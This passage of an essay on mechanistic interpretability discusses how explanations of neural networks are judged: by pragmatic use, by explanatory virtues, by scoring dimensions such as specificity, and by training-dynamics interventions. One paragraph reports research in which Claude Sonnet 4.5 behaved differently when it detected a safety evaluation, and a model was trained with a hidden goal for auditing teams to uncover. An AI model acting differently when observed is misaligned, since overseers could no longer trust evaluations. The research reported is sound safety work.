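In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect derivations of this sort to grow into a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory would mostly describe aggregate quantities, so it seems more likely to predict when a type of head forms than which head becomes that type.

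### Explanations judged by their use

In 2025 Neel Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers should work on tasks they can test on today's models and that stand in for problems expected in more powerful ones. They may use any method, including ones that ignore the model's internals, and don't need a full account of the mechanism.

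In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety evaluation. Researchers found a direction in its activations that suppressed this awareness, so they could observe how the model behaved without it. In another, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams to find it. This let them directly compare the teams' techniques.

The pragmatic standard is demanding in that a method has to beat simple alternatives such as prompting, but meeting it doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is true. ROME changes facts effectively, but its success is poor evidence of where the model had stored them. Leo Gao, who defends the more ambitious aim of complete understanding, objects that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. He is right, but for now the objection also applies to the ambitious programme, because no current method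 comes close to providing a complete understanding of a large model.

Méloux and colleagues see the pragmatic standard as one way to accept that many circuits and algorithms can fit the same network. An explanation that only has to predict or control behaviour doesn't have to be unique. This works as long as the rival explanations agree about the cases that matter. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 and the original 26 heads failed this condition, because they implied different answers when both names appeared twice.

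### Virtues and scores

Since no single standard is enough, some researchers propose judging explanations by several. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) assess mechanistic explanations from several perspectives in the philosophy of science, though Barez and colleagues consider that work largely conceptual. Biderman and colleagues start from Thomas Kuhn's explanatory virtues, which they list as accuracy, internal consistency, consistency with other theories, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

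An explanation can have some of these virtues and lack others. The account of modular addition is simple and accurate but narrow in scope, because language models seem to make little use of the procedure. The bracket circuit in the sparse model leaves out dozens of neurons, but it was fruitful because it led researchers to predict that the model would make a mistake on long lists.

Barez and colleagues aim for something easier to measure, and propose five dimensions:

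| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for | Share of inputs on which they have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives new seeds, settings and wordings | Agreement between seeds |
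| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Share of performance lost without them |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Improvement in people's predictions |

Specificity is a useful addition to necessity and sufficiency. It is a part's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of controls. If removing a circuit lowers the score on its own task by 2 points and on each of three other tasks by 2 points, its specificity is 0.25. Many circuits would probably score low, because removing another task's circuit can lower a task's score about as much as removing the task's own circuit.

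The scores still need interpretation. Barez and colleagues define necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to normal performance. The three name movers in GPT-2 score only 0.05 on this measure because backup heads compensate when they are ablated. Low stability across checkpoints can also reflect a real change in the model, as when head 4.6 in Pythia-160M stopped moving names. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics may suit some cases better and that their thresholds need calibrating. The framework is most useful for showing what a study left out, since researchers who report all five dimensions can't choose only the favourable ones.

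### Does the history of a network matter?

One objection to studying training at all is that a model's weights determine what it computes, regardless of how they were produced. If someone typed the weights of GPT-2 into a computer by hand, the copy would produce the same outputs and respond in the same way to every ablation and patch.

Naomi Saphra argued in 2023 that researchers can fully understand a model's internals only by considering how they developed. According to Barez and colleagues, Saphra worries that researchers who study only the final checkpoint may be wrong about the function or origin of what they find. Biderman and colleagues make a similar case. Studying training can show which structures the model needed, which are leftovers, and which descriptions hold across runs, though the arguments for these three uses are not equally strong.

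Calling a structure "needed" can mean that the finished network depends on it, which ablation can test. It can also mean that the network could not have learned without it, which only an intervention during training can test, as one did for BERT's grammar heads.

Calling a structure a leftover means claiming that it does little now but did something earlier. Researchers can establish the first part by studying the finished network, but they need its training history to establish the second. Knowing that history may also stop them from inventing a present purpose for the structure. Biderman and colleagues' example is the class-selective neurons in image networks. They describe these neurons as damaging performance, but the experiments on accuracy gave mixed results, and the neurons remain important in the last layers.

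Testing whether a description holds across training runs requires other models, and fully trained ones are often enough. Biderman and colleagues argue that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description, because a model trained from another seed would use a different neuron. That is a good argument for a scientist who wants to understand language models in general. But the claim could still be true of one model, and an engineer who has to repair that model may need this detail.

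The objection therefore holds for what a particular network computes now, but the defenders of training are right about why it came to do so and what it needed to learn. Predicting how further training will change the network requires knowing how networks learn, but not necessarily how this one reached its current state.

Training can also provide evidence about the finished network without determining what it computes. In Pythia-410M, the linear mapping's fit improved as the model learned to pick the right name, while the most flexible mapping fitted almost perfectly from the start. This suggests that the linear mapping depends on something the model learned. Sutter and colleagues find this conclusion intuitive but say they can't justify it formally.

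### Combining the two kinds of study

The weakest combined design is to track a structure and a behaviour across checkpoints. It can rule out some explanations, since a head that forms long after a behaviour first appears can't have caused that first appearance. But many things change together in training, as they do in Pythia around step 1,000, and an ability may be present in the hidden states before it shows in the output.

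Comparing seeds is somewhat better because it shows whether the link recurs. Biderman and colleagues cite a study that trained hundreds of small models and found that particular attention patterns correlated with particular ways of handling unfamiliar inputs. The main confound is a common cause. For example, two Pythia-410M runs were unusual in both accuracy and the number of neurons involved in agreement, but spikes in their loss could explain both. If every run develops the structure, as with BERT's grammar heads, comparing seeds can't show what would happen without it.

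Changing the training data is an actual intervention. Barez and colleagues describe experiments with synthetic sequences in which transformers learned from context only if items came in bursts and many classes were rare. In a larger experiment, researchers trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters each on differently filtered data, and showed that filtering could remove knowledge used as a proxy for biological hazards. These experiments show that the data affect the ability, but the data may not do so through the part of the model suspected of producing it. The same problem arose with the repetitive text that strengthens induction heads.

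Changing the structure, with a penalty or a different architecture, usually gives the best evidence because it targets the suspected part. But the change may also have unintended effects that confound the result, as with both the penalty on BERT's grammatical attention and the smeared keys. So a careful change to the data, with matched controls, can be more convincing than a crude change to the structure.

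Researchers can strengthen either kind of intervention by branching several runs from one checkpoint, so that the runs share everything up to that point. Barez and colleagues call these forked runs. Each condition needs more than one seed, because branches that start early can reach quite different solutions through random noise alone. Forked runs could help answer the open question of whether function-vector heads depend on induction heads. One could branch Pythia shortly before induction heads form, then block induction attention in some runs and an equal amount of other attention in the rest.
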